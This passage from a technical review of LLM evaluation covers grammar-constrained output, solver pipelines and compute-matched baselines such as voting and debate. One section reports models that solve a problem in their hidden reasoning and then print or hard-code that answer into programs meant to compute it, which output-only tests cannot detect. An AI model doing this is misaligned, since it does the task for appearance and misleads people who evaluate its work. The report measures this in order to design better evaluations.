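Each Z is at most 1, so the division can't lower the result, and it raises the result whenever the mask removes something the model might have written along the way.

For example, suppose the correct answer is 28 and the grammar permits only two digits. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to starting with "2", 0.2 to "3" and 0.3 to the word "The". After "2", it gives 0.6 to "8", 0.2 to "7" and 0.2 to a decimal point. Without the mask, it writes exactly "28" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.7 at the first step and 0.8 at the second, so with the mask the probability of "28" is 0.30 / (0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.54.

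Permitted wrong answers also gain probability; in the example, "27" rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, point out that each answer has its own product of Zs, so masking favours answers whose permitted tokens the model gave low probability. A wrong answer can therefore gain more than the right one. This can't reduce the expected accuracy of a single sampled answer under the conditions of the proof, but it could change which answer wins a majority vote.

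The result also holds when the model always picks the most likely token, as it did in most of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. If the unmasked model writes the correct answer and the grammar permits it, each token in that answer was the most likely overall, so it is still the most likely among the permitted tokens.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that only one spelling of the correct answer is accepted, so in the example every reply that begins with "The" is wrong. If nine in ten of those replies read "The answer is 28" and the scorer accepts them, unmasked accuracy is 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57, and masking lowers it to 0.54.

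The two studies scored malformed replies differently, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even when the format was broken, and found that enforcement slightly reduced accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues counted any reply that didn't parse as wrong, and found that enforcement improved accuracy. Gemma 2 9B scored 86.7% on GSM8K when they enforced JSON but 0% when they only requested it, because only 0.2% of its unenforced replies parsed. One common failure across their models was correct JSON wrapped in a Markdown code fence (marks that set off a block of code). They acknowledge that if a scorer accepts the fence, the grammar must also permit it for the guarantee to apply.

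Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, scored the same replies from three models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) with and without requiring valid JSON. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field lowered accuracy by 8.7 points (from 19.7% to 11.0%) when correct answers in malformed JSON counted, and by 1.0 point (from 12.0% to 11.0%) when only valid JSON counted.

Another of Ray's results is harder to reconcile with the proof. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries in JSON. All its entries were valid with or without enforcement, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement on. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's duration, such as 180 minutes for a request of 30. If the prompt was identical and the grammar accepted the unmasked entries exactly as the model wrote them, masking couldn't have caused the drop. Spelling is again a plausible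 cause. Enforcement software often fixes the order of the fields and the spacing, while a scorer accepts any order, so the mask may have blocked the model's usual way of writing a correct entry. A fault in the software is also possible, but someone deploying this system would lose the 43.5 points in either case.

The proof also assumes a fixed reasoning trace. Nguyen and colleagues' cleanest experiment meets this condition because one model solved each problem in prose before a second model extracted the answer, with or without a mask. Masking improved GSM8K accuracy for all nine models tested, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Some of that gain comes from the scoring. The grammar required a whole number, which prevented answers such as "28.00" that the exact-match scorer rejected even when the value was correct.

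They also separated enforcement of the layout from a rule about the answer itself. For Last Letter, the rule required exactly four letters:

| Model and layout (Last Letter accuracy, %) | Not enforced | Layout enforced | Layout and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning inside JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, prose and then JSON | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, prose and then JSON | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
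| SmolLM3 3B, reasoning inside JSON | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B, prose and then JSON | 53.6 | 53.6 | 63.4 |

Enforcing the layout made a large difference to Qwen3.5 9B inside JSON, and none in the other four rows. The four-letter rule helped more consistently, but it also gave the constrained side extra information. Sometimes the rule only removed the spaces from "H E N E". In other cases it corrected a real mistake, such as when a model listed the letters o, y, a and a and then answered "oya". SmolLM3's scores support Lee and colleagues' main finding. With the layout enforced in both cases, asking the model to reason inside JSON lowered its score by 53.4 points.

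The guarantee no longer holds once the grammar limits the reasoning itself. A grammar could guarantee failure by excluding every sound line of reasoning, or success by permitting only sound ones. Real grammars exclude some sound and some unsound reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that they can either raise or lower accuracy. They forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", a very mild constraint on reasoning. Qwen3 1.7B gained 1.9 points on GSM8K, while Qwen3.5 4B lost 6.6 points on problems from the 2026 AIME competition.

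### Grammars that leave no room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) analyses a grammar that permits only a finite set of final answers, such as "yes" and "no". The model can then write only a bounded number of tokens, and it passes through a fixed number of layers for each one, so the number of sequential steps it can take doesn't grow with the size of the question. The paper proves that such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates.

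Deciding whether a directed network contains a path from one given point to another is probably outside this class. Unless TC⁰ equals the class NL, which most theorists doubt, no model under such a grammar can solve this problem for networks of every size. A companion result shows that this limit disappears if the grammar permits a reasoning string of any length before the answer. For any step-by-step computation, there is then a model that can carry it out and still end with a permitted answer.

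This limit is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, because the proof holds the trace fixed and the grammar here removes it. The limit doesn't apply to a JSON schema with an open-ended reasoning field, because that grammar permits infinitely many replies. It also concerns what is possible in principle, so it can't be used to predict how many points a given model will lose on school maths.

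In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths word problems with variables in place of numbers, nine models wrote 17 to 36 tokens on average under a strict grammar. Chain-of-thought replies averaged well over 100 tokens and scored 0 to 8 points higher. When the same models answered directly, with no grammar and no request to reason, they scored between 5 points below and 1 point above their results under the grammar. So the missing reasoning explains the lower scores, and the grammar itself did little harm. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the grammar let models reason in comments, and all three models tested scored higher with it than with unconstrained chain-of-thought.

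### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The popular remedy is to let the model reason in prose and impose the format only on what follows. CRANE does this within one reply by applying the mask only between an opening and a closing delimiter that the model writes. With CRANE, Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 38% on GSM-Symbolic, compared with 29% for both the strict grammar and chain-of-thought. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft and then produce the constrained output with the draft in its context. Across six models and four test sets, this raised the share of replies that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%.

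Lee and colleagues compared two versions. In one, the model answered in prose and a second call converted the answer to the required format. In the other, the model wrote a hidden reasoning trace before its formatted reply.

| Remedy | Average gain over formatting directly | Combinations improved | Combinations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second call to format | 6.8 points | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
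| Hidden reasoning first | 9.2 points | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 |

The second call more than recovered the accuracy lost to the format. On GPQA, Olmo 3.1 32B scored about 8 points higher with two calls than in its free-form replies, so the second call must have changed some answers or put others into a form the scorer could read.

The remedy loses nothing if the user needs only a readable format. In Ray's calendar test, repackaging the model's unenforced entries with a few lines of ordinary code kept the full 91.5%. But a user who wants the structured steps to *produce* the answer may not get that. Reddy and colleagues give the example 3(2x − 1) = 81, where x is 14. When forced to answer in JSON straight away, the model wrote 27, an intermediate result (81 divided by 3). After a free draft, which had settled the answer before the JSON began, it gave 14 a probability close to 1.

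The same thing can happen with steps. Suppose a model works out in a draft that the car park holds 5 cars, then fills in a structured record with the steps "3", "2" and "3 + 2 = 5". These steps may be how the model reached its answer, or it may have made them up to fit that answer. In a solver pipeline, the interpreter still computes the answer from the program, but the program may only print 5. A small accuracy gap for a pipeline where the model reasons first is therefore weak evidence of how well the model reasons *through* the structure.

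### Hidden reasoning before a solver program

This problem can arise even if the developer doesn't add a draft. Many current models write a long reasoning trace before every reply, and a solver pipeline usually keeps only the program. If the model works out the answer in the trace, it has solved the problem during translation, before the solver runs.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often this happens. They had three open models write programs for scheduling, logic and planning problems, with instructions to leave the solving to the program. A separate language model then labelled the paragraphs of 2,000 traces, and it agreed with a human annotator on 94% of a sample. In 85% of the traces, the model tried out or ruled out possible values, which is the solver's task. In 77%, those passages alone stated a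 complete answer. (They left out leading closed models, whose providers return at most a summary of the trace.)

Most of the programs then computed the answer from scratch. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) used the trace's answer in some way. Of these, 47 only printed it, 88 hard-coded some of its decisions, and 28 searched in an order chosen to reach it.

When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that merely printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that computed their own. Another 37 of those 84 produced the same wrong answer as the trace, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before it began either task. When the trace was right, every program that merely printed its answer passed, so a test that checks only outputs can't distinguish these programs from ones that compute the answer.

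Copying also distorts the accuracy gap. Suppose a share h of programs copy an answer from free reasoning, that copying is unrelated to difficulty, and that copied answers are as accurate as the free-form baseline. If F is free-form accuracy and P is the accuracy of programs that do their own computing, then

measured gap = F − [h × F + (1 − h) × P] = (1 − h) × (F − P).

When h is 9%, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 9.1. But copying was concentrated in a few places. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced 40 of the 47 printed answers, all on 100 meeting-planning problems in Python. There h is 40%, so the same gap would be measured as 6 points. If programs are the more accurate method, copying shrinks their measured advantage in the same proportion.

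Falling accuracy on harder problems is weaker evidence. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) found that, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, Python programs were less than half as accurate on the most constrained fifth of problems as on the least constrained fifth. A solver should handle the search as problems grow, so the drop could mean that the models were solving the problems themselves, but longer problems are also harder to translate. Amonkar and colleagues found no link between the amount of solving in a reasoning trace and the accuracy of the program on the same problem.

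Telling the model not to solve the problem isn't an adequate control. Two versions of a warning cut the solver-like share of the traces by only about a quarter. The number of meeting plans GPT-OSS-120B printed fell from 40 to 0 or 1, but under one of the warnings the number of programs that hard-coded decisions from the trace rose from 11 to 15.

Extra experimental arms work better:

| Arm | What it takes away | What else it changes |
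|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning off | Working before the program | The model also has less room to plan its code |
| Placeholders for the values | The numbers needed to reach an answer | It suits only problems whose values separate cleanly from their structure |
| Facts and question in separate calls | The question, from the call that encodes the facts | The translator can't tell which facts matter |

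Switching off hidden reasoning makes sense only if the free-form baseline loses it too. In a hypothetical case, prose scores 90% and the solver pipeline 89% with hidden reasoning on, but 70% and 62% with it off, so the gap grows from 1 point to 8. The hidden reasoning trace may have been supplying answers or helping the model write working code. Amonkar and colleagues saw signs of the second effect, since 25% of programs crashed when the trace contained no solving, compared with 12% when it did.

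Placeholders help tell these explanations apart. Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name, time and duration in two scheduling datasets with a label such as Person1 or T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The model could still plan its code at length but had no values to work out the answer with. Solver-like text fell by 97%, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +5.9. On meeting planning in Python, GPT-OSS-120B went from 66% to 82%, partly because it could no longer copy its own wrong answers. Placeholders made Qwen3.8 27B's reasoning 54% longer, in some cases because it was allowing for values it couldn't see.

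The call that translates the facts into code can't aim for the answer if it isn't given the question. In the car park example, the first call would be given only the facts that the car park holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive, and would write a line of Python for each number. A second call would be given the question and the names of the two variables, but not their values, and would write the line that combines them. The question is easy to guess from so short a problem, so this arm is more informative when the facts could support several different questions. The arm also makes translation harder, because the first call has to encode every fact that might matter and the second has to use the first call's variable names correctly. A drop in accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of how much the pipeline relied on the first call having the question. If accuracy doesn't drop, the first call can't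 have been selecting facts to suit an answer.

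## Matching the compute budget

Putting the facts and the question into separate calls makes it harder for a model to fit its program to an answer, but it also doubles the number of calls. Factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a fresh context, needs even more calls. If such a pipeline beats a single free-form reply, the gain may come from the structure or from the extra compute. Free-form reasoning could have used that compute for a longer chain, or for several chains and a majority vote. If the pipeline loses despite using more compute, the gap at equal compute is probably larger than the measured one.

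Researchers therefore try to give constrained and free-form reasoning the same compute budget, but budgets that are equal in one unit can be very unequal in another.

### What each unit counts

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Requests to the model | Length: a ten-token reply and a 30,000-token chain count the same |
| Output tokens | Text the model writes | Prompts, including those sent again with every call, and hidden reasoning if the count covers only visible text |
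| Total tokens | Prompts and output | The difference in cost between reading a token and writing one |
| Money | The provider's bill | Solver time on the team's own machines |
| Arithmetic operations | Calculations inside the model | Time spent moving the model's weights out of memory |
| Elapsed time | Seconds from question to answer | How much hardware was running in parallel |

The bill is a weighted sum of input and output. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write it as

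cost = α_in × n_in + α_out × n_out,

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and each α is the provider's price per token. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, weight input tokens by the ratio of the two prices, which expresses the budget in output-equivalent tokens. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so an input token counted as one-sixth of an output token.

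Wang and colleagues preferred an unweighted total of input and output tokens, partly because many providers charged the same price for both at the time. When output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens, this total overstates the cost of a pipeline with long prompts and short outputs. Many providers also discount prompt text they have recently processed. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) suggests giving this cached input its own weight and reporting the raw counts as well.

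The number of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to speed. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that generation time also depends on how long the hardware takes to move the model's weights from memory to the processor. They estimate both the calculation time and the transfer time and include them in their accounting. Elapsed time can mean the total for all the calls or only the time for the longest series of calls that have to wait for each other. Seven independent subquestions, for example, can run at once, so their elapsed time is shorter by the second measure.

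Token counts don't include the work a solver does. That work is negligible for school arithmetic, but a solver searching for a feasible timetable may run for minutes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi logs tool calls separately and asks researchers to give the constrained and free-form models the same tools. That isn't quite possible with a solver pipeline, because the solver is part of the constraint being tested. A useful extra baseline is a free-form model that can call a Python interpreter at any point. The results then need to list solver time separately.

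One-off costs are easy to forget because they come before the test. If a team spends $500 on designing prompts and training a translator, that adds 50 cents to each of 1,000 test questions, but only a twentieth of a cent to each of a million questions in deployment. Searching for a good pipeline also raises the risk of claiming a gain that isn't real. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage, failing to account for the search led to a false claim of a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% under a nested selection procedure.

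### One pipeline, five equal budgets

Suppose a free-form sample uses a 1,000-token prompt and 300 output tokens. A decomposition pipeline makes 7 calls, each with a 1,000-token prompt, and writes 600 output tokens in all. The equal-budget baseline is a majority vote over as many free-form samples as the pipeline's cost would buy:

| Unit | Pipeline | One free-form sample | Samples at equal budget |
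|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 600 | 300 | 2 |
| Money, at GPT-5.4 mini's prices (output-equivalent tokens) | 1,767 | 467 | 3 |
| Total tokens | 7,600 | 1,300 | 5 |
| Calls | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Total tokens, free-form prompt counted once | 7,600 | 300, plus 1,000 once | 22 |

The last row follows Wang and colleagues in counting the prompt once when a provider draws several samples from it in parallel, but it counts all seven of the pipeline's prompts. That is fair if the prompts differ substantially. If they are nearly identical because each repeats the same long set of worked examples, the provider may be able to reuse most of the computation for them too. Counting the pipeline's prompt once as well reduces its total to 1,600 tokens and the baseline from 22 samples back to 2.

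The unit used to match compute can determine which method scores higher. Suppose the pipeline scores 75%. If free-form voting gets 2 samples at equal output tokens and scores 70%, the accuracy gap is −5 points. If it gets 5 samples at equal total tokens and scores 75%, the gap is zero. If its prompt is counted only once, so that it gets 22 samples and scores 78%, the gap is +3 points.

Budgets can rarely be matched exactly, since 7,600 tokens are enough for 5.8 samples and the baseline must use a whole number. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's sensible rule is that a system has shown a gain over a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of the resource. A claim that the pipeline is better therefore requires a baseline with 6 samples. If a baseline with 5 samples matches or beats the pipeline, that is enough to show that the pipeline has no advantage at this budget, because the baseline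 used fewer tokens.

### Voting as the baseline to beat

Wang and colleagues made the first serious effort to account for compute budgets when comparing reasoning strategies. They complained that papers introducing elaborate strategies usually compared them with baselines that had used far less compute. Most of the strategies they tested, and most of the systems in later studies of this kind, are not constrained pipelines as this report defines them. Many are multi-agent systems, in which several model calls take one another's output as input. But some of these break a question into parts much as a decomposition pipeline does, and they incur the same kinds of overhead.

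The researchers tested seven strategies with five models on 100 questions from each of five datasets covering maths, common sense and multi-step facts. They capped each question at 20 queries or 10,000 tokens and chose settings that nearly reached the cap. Voting used 20 reasoning chains, and debate used six agents for three rounds, or 18 queries. Reflexion, in which a model answers, criticises its own answer and tries again, used ten attempts and nine reflections. The researchers then plotted accuracy against queries and against tokens.

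Voting over ordinary reasoning chains beat debate and Reflexion on four of the five datasets and matched them on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions. In most settings, it also beat Least-to-Most prompting, which splits a question into simpler ones before answering. The exception was again HotpotQA, where a strategy that plans before solving did better than plain voting when its answers were also chosen by vote.

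Debate and voting are the same method for the first six queries, because the six agents answer independently in the first round. From the seventh query on, the agents read each other's answers. Accuracy then rose more slowly than with voting, and each round used more tokens than the last because there was more to read. The answers also became less varied from round to round, which suggests that agents were copying each other's mistakes.

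The clear exception was Tree of Thoughts, which proposes several partial solutions, has a model judge them, and continues only from the promising ones. It was tested on the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With GPT-4, the accuracy of other strategies levelled off early, and Tree of Thoughts beat them by a wide margin even after the researchers accounted for its cost. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it did much worse than voting. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, while GPT-4 still proposed the solutions, cut the cost of running 100 puzzles from $159.87 to $33.53 and lowered the share solved from 76% to 72%.

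This exception matters for solver pipelines. The Game of 24 is a search problem, and more independent attempts help little if nearly all of them miss. Tree of Thoughts uses tokens to search, whereas a solver pipeline would need only a short program that could try every combination on an ordinary computer in well under a second. On problems like these, a comparison at equal tokens will strongly favour the pipeline, which is fair if the user pays by the token.

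### Equal thinking tokens

Comparing reasoning models that write a long hidden trace before each reply requires a different unit of compute. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. One chain received the whole budget, while each multi-agent system divided the same budget among its calls.

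Two of their designs resemble decomposition pipelines. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, and each worker passes its result to the next. In the parallel one, workers solve roughly independent subtasks. Both end with a call that combines the results. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, which require several linked facts. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models and both sets of questions:

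| Thinking-token allowance | Single chain | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens no system has room for useful reasoning, so the single chain's large deficit there means little. At larger budgets, the single chain leads in every row, but its lead over parallel subtasks shrinks from 4.9 points at 1,000 tokens to 2.7 at 10,000, and its lead over debate almost disappears.

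Tran and Kiela slightly overstate their results when they conclude that a single chain is best, or statistically tied for best, at every allowance above the lowest. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sequential steps scored 66.0% on FRAMES at 500 tokens, while the single chain scored 60.0%. On MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8% and the single chain 42.8%. The claims about statistical ties need some caution because some of the reported 95% intervals don't contain their estimates (debate's 45.8% has an interval of 46.1% to 47.7%).

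The token allowance was also a maximum that the systems didn't have to reach. With an allowance of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 724 thinking tokens in a single chain and scored 41.7%. It averaged 1,556 with parallel subtasks and scored 31.9%, and averaged 2,506 in debate and scored 36.0%. The single chain's lead is more convincing because it used less than half as many thinking tokens as either alternative and had no re-sent prompts, which the thinking-token count leaves out.

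Actual spending in dollars can also be far below the maximum allowed. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) estimates that one published pipeline for competition maths could cost up to $1,920 per question under its stated limits, but typically cost about $372.

Another way to match compute is to set a minimum amount of reasoning instead of a maximum. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) inserted the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop thinking too early. This makes models use the budget, but the extra reasoning may not help, and it may make the answer worse if the model had already reached one.

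### What the information argument covers

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single chain to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model can see, and M the messages that a multi-agent system produces from C. Because M depends on Y only through C, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Passing messages can't add information about the answer. It follows that the best possible predictor with access to C makes no more errors than the best possible predictor with access only to M. The proof is short: whoever has C can write the same messages and then do whatever the reader of the messages would have done.

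In the example about The Shins and Paramore, the messages are "1996" and "2004". A model given the whole question could produce both dates itself and compare them. If one subanswer left out something relevant, such as a dispute about when the band formed, a final call that received only the subanswers could not recover it.

But the theorem compares ideal predictors, and a language model isn't one. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, so a message that gives them as 89 and 97 adds no information in this sense, though it saves the reader most of the work of factoring. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the general point that a model with limited compute can gain from more computation on information it already has, and that exchanging messages is one way to do that computation. The theorem therefore doesn't show which of two methods is better when both use the same number of tokens.

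The argument is weak against a solver pipeline because of the same gap between information and computation. A solver's output follows entirely from the program, so it contains no new information, but the model might never have found it by itself. The argument fails for a tool that brings in outside facts, such as a search engine, because the tool's results no longer depend on the answer only through C.

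Real models also use long or noisy contexts badly. Tran and Kiela model this by replacing C with a degraded version of it. The theorem still guarantees that messages made from the full C carry no more information than C does, but they may carry more than the degraded version. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the input to Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, allowing 1,000 thinking tokens. With 30% of the input tokens masked, the single chain scored 23.4% and sequential steps scored 22.1%. With 70% masked, the single chain scored 22.0% and sequential steps scored 23.1%. Replacing tokens with random words produced a clearer reversal. The single chain stayed ahead throughout when they added irrelevant sentences, and deleting tokens produced no steady trend. The predicted reversal therefore occurs with some kinds of damage, but the effects are small.

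Splitting the context between model calls can do much more harm than having them exchange messages about a shared context. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a task in which a model picks the best of four candidates on ten criteria. One call to Llama 3.1 8B with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. Five copies that each saw part of the evidence and then debated were right 18.2% of the time and used 23,604 tokens. The task is a deliberate worst case, since every partial view favours the same wrong candidate. A pipeline that isolates its subquestions to improve faithfulness faces a milder form of this risk when a subquestion omits something its answer depends on.

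### Requested, reported and visible tokens

Matching thinking tokens requires a way to count them, and with closed models this is harder than it sounds. Google's setting for the thinking budget in Gemini 2.5 is a guide that the model may undershoot or overshoot. Tran and Kiela compared three numbers for each run: the tokens they requested, the tokens Google's interface reported, and an estimate from the visible reasoning text. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue:

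| System | Requested | Reported | Visible (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 1,000 | 637 | 354 |
| Single chain | 10,000 | 1,687 | 359 |
| Sequential steps | 10,000 | 1,681 | 977 |

Increasing the request tenfold raised the reported count less than threefold and barely changed the amount of visible text. At a request of 10,000, the two systems had the same reported count, but the sequential one produced 2.7 times as much visible text.

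Tran and Kiela describe the reported token counts as inflated and suggest that they may include reasoning the interface doesn't show. If the visible text is only a summary, however, the reported count is the better measure of compute and the visible count is nearly useless. Outsiders can't determine which count is more accurate. Tran and Kiela matched the requested budget because it was the only number they could control. That choice is defensible, but it means the Gemini results compare conditions with equal requested budgets, which may not have used equal compute.

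The free-form baseline can also look weaker than it is if the model uses only part of its token budget. With the requested budget held at 10,000 tokens, adding instructions to the single-chain prompt to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported thinking from 1,687 to 3,000 tokens and its accuracy on MuSiQue from 33.8% to 36.9%. The open models did not improve consistently. Researchers who match requested budgets should therefore check how much of the budget each side used, and whether a different prompt would have led the baseline to use more.

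### The cost of reading everything again

Every call in a pipeline has to read its instructions, its worked examples and whatever earlier calls have passed on. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for what remains. With a total budget of B tokens, N calls, and S tokens of instructions and re-sent text across all of them,

room to reason per call = (B − S) / N,

or zero if S exceeds B. In the earlier example, the pipeline's 7,600 tokens include 7,000 tokens of prompts, which leaves about 86 tokens per call. A single free-form call with the same total would have 6,600 tokens for its reasoning.

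The overhead grows faster if the steps depend on each other. If each of the 7 calls also takes the outputs of all earlier calls as input, the pipeline reads another 1,800 tokens (21 reads of earlier outputs, at about 86 tokens each). Its total rises to 9,400 tokens, and the equal-token baseline goes from 5 samples to 7. The number of added tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

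Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study the case in which reading and reasoning also compete for space inside each call. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, fixed overhead takes c, and each of n − 1 messages from other agents takes m, then the room left for reasoning is

g = W − q − c − (n − 1) × m.

They measured how accuracy depends on g by cutting a single model's replies off at various lengths. Accuracy was close to zero when g was shorter than a typical solution, rose steeply around that length and then levelled off. A curve of the form

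accuracy = p_max × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

fitted well, where p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the length at which the model reaches half of it, and κ sets the steepness.

This can have an abrupt effect on accuracy. In a hypothetical example, five agents write messages of 200 tokens each, and each agent has a window of 1,200 tokens, of which the question takes 150 and overhead takes 50. An agent that reads the other four messages has 200 tokens left for reasoning, while one that reads none has 1,000. If p_max is 90%, g₀ is 300 and κ is 4, a single agent's accuracy is about 15% when it reads the messages and 89% when it doesn't. With a window of 6,000 tokens, it would be about 90% in both cases.

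Across five open models, four sets of questions and 980 combinations of window and group size, voting without communication matched or beat debate in 93% of the combinations. Voting was significantly better in 57%, and debate in 0.5%. In the smallest window, 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42.0 points on average, or by 13.7 after the researchers excluded cases in which debate had only the minimum room to write. By 6,000 tokens the lead was under one point, so a study's estimate of how much worse debate performs depends on which window sizes it tests.

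The collapse depends on the agents sharing a context window. It vanished when Nguyen, Gupta and Le set the reading cost to zero in their model, as if each agent had a full window to itself. Many decomposition pipelines start each call in a fresh context with plenty of room, so re-sent text won't crowd out their reasoning, but it is still billed. Debate in these experiments used up to 49 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens, so a comparison that counted only output would have missed most of the increase.

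A limit on output alone can produce a similar effect. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) examines models whose thinking and final answer share one output limit, and finds that answering without thinking wins at matched budgets when the limit is tight. It splits accuracy at a limit of L tokens into

accuracy = α_c × F_L + α_t × (1 − F_L),

where F_L is the share of chains that finish within the limit, α_c is the accuracy of finished chains and α_t that of truncated ones. In Fan's JSON experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the limit cut off about half the replies, α_c was about 95% and α_t about 8%. Raising the limit mostly changes F_L, which is why an accuracy gap at one limit says so little about the gap at another.

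### Accuracy curves instead of one matched point

These are reasons to measure both sides at several budgets and plot a curve for each. Nolasque and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly. They ran two systems on 1,000 questions about financial reports at 14 budgets, from 250 to 42,000 output-equivalent tokens. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single call. The other had to plan first, then drafted answers in a fixed format and passed them to a program that checked the sources, units and arithmetic. Larger budgets allowed more drafts and repairs.

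| Budget (output-equivalent tokens) | Single call | Planned and checked | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% | +17.9 |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% | −3.4 |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% | about −4 |

The structured system would have looked worse in a comparison run only at 1,000 tokens and better in one run only at 1,500. At 1,000 tokens, the required planning call used up the budget and left nothing for an answer.

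The upper part of these curves is less informative about the effect of structure. The single call could write at most 256 tokens at every budget, so a larger budget gave it more retrieved evidence but no further reasoning or attempts. It also lacked the structured system's checking program. There was no voting baseline, and a free-form system that could sample several answers and vote might have closed a gap of 3 to 5 points.

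Studies that do include voting disagree on whether mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model draft answers and later calls merge them, beats it. Wunderlich and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, measuring cost as estimated computing time. A single chain scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times that budget, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, measuring cost in total tokens. At equal cost, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8 points below). The two studies differ in model size, unit of cost and settings, and nobody has varied these one at a time. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) also favours structure, though by only one task. A model with a reviewer passed 14 of 15 hard coding tasks with an average of 2,643 tokens, while longer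 reasoning passed 13 with 4,137.

The wider evidence tends to favour voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems, five of which reported baselines for both a single reply and several samples. In those five, 123 comparisons showed a gain over a single reply, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the baseline used several samples. He chose the nine studies without a systematic search, and six of them were designed to question multi-agent gains, so the proportion may not be typical.

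His own experiment also shows that the unit of compute can change which of two close methods scores higher. Debate trailed voting by 1.5 points when he counted prompts and output, but led by 0.2 when he counted only output. Both differences are well within the noise.

With a pool of 24 samples per question, a team can draw the free-form curve without further model calls by computing the result of a vote over any smaller number of samples. The pool has to use at least as much compute as the pipeline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi began with 16 samples, but one debate used as much compute as 22, so he had to extend the curve beyond his data for his first estimate. When he added eight samples per question, debate's deficit grew from 1.5 points to 2.6.

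A curve for voting alone may understate what free-form reasoning can do, because using the same number of tokens for one long chain might work better. At each budget, the free-form side should use the arrangement that did best on the tuning questions. The pipeline's arrangement should be chosen the same way, with the options of more subquestions, longer reasoning or voting. Choosing arrangements on the test questions would favor the side with more options.

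Six budgets, each double the last, will usually cover the range from where one method can barely finish to where both stop improving. Each budget needs enough questions for a reliable comparison. Iacobacci and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME and found that voting over five chains led one long chain by 6.7 points at 10,000 thinking tokens but trailed it by 10 points at 20,000. With 30 problems, those gaps are only two and three answers, so the reversal may well be due to chance.

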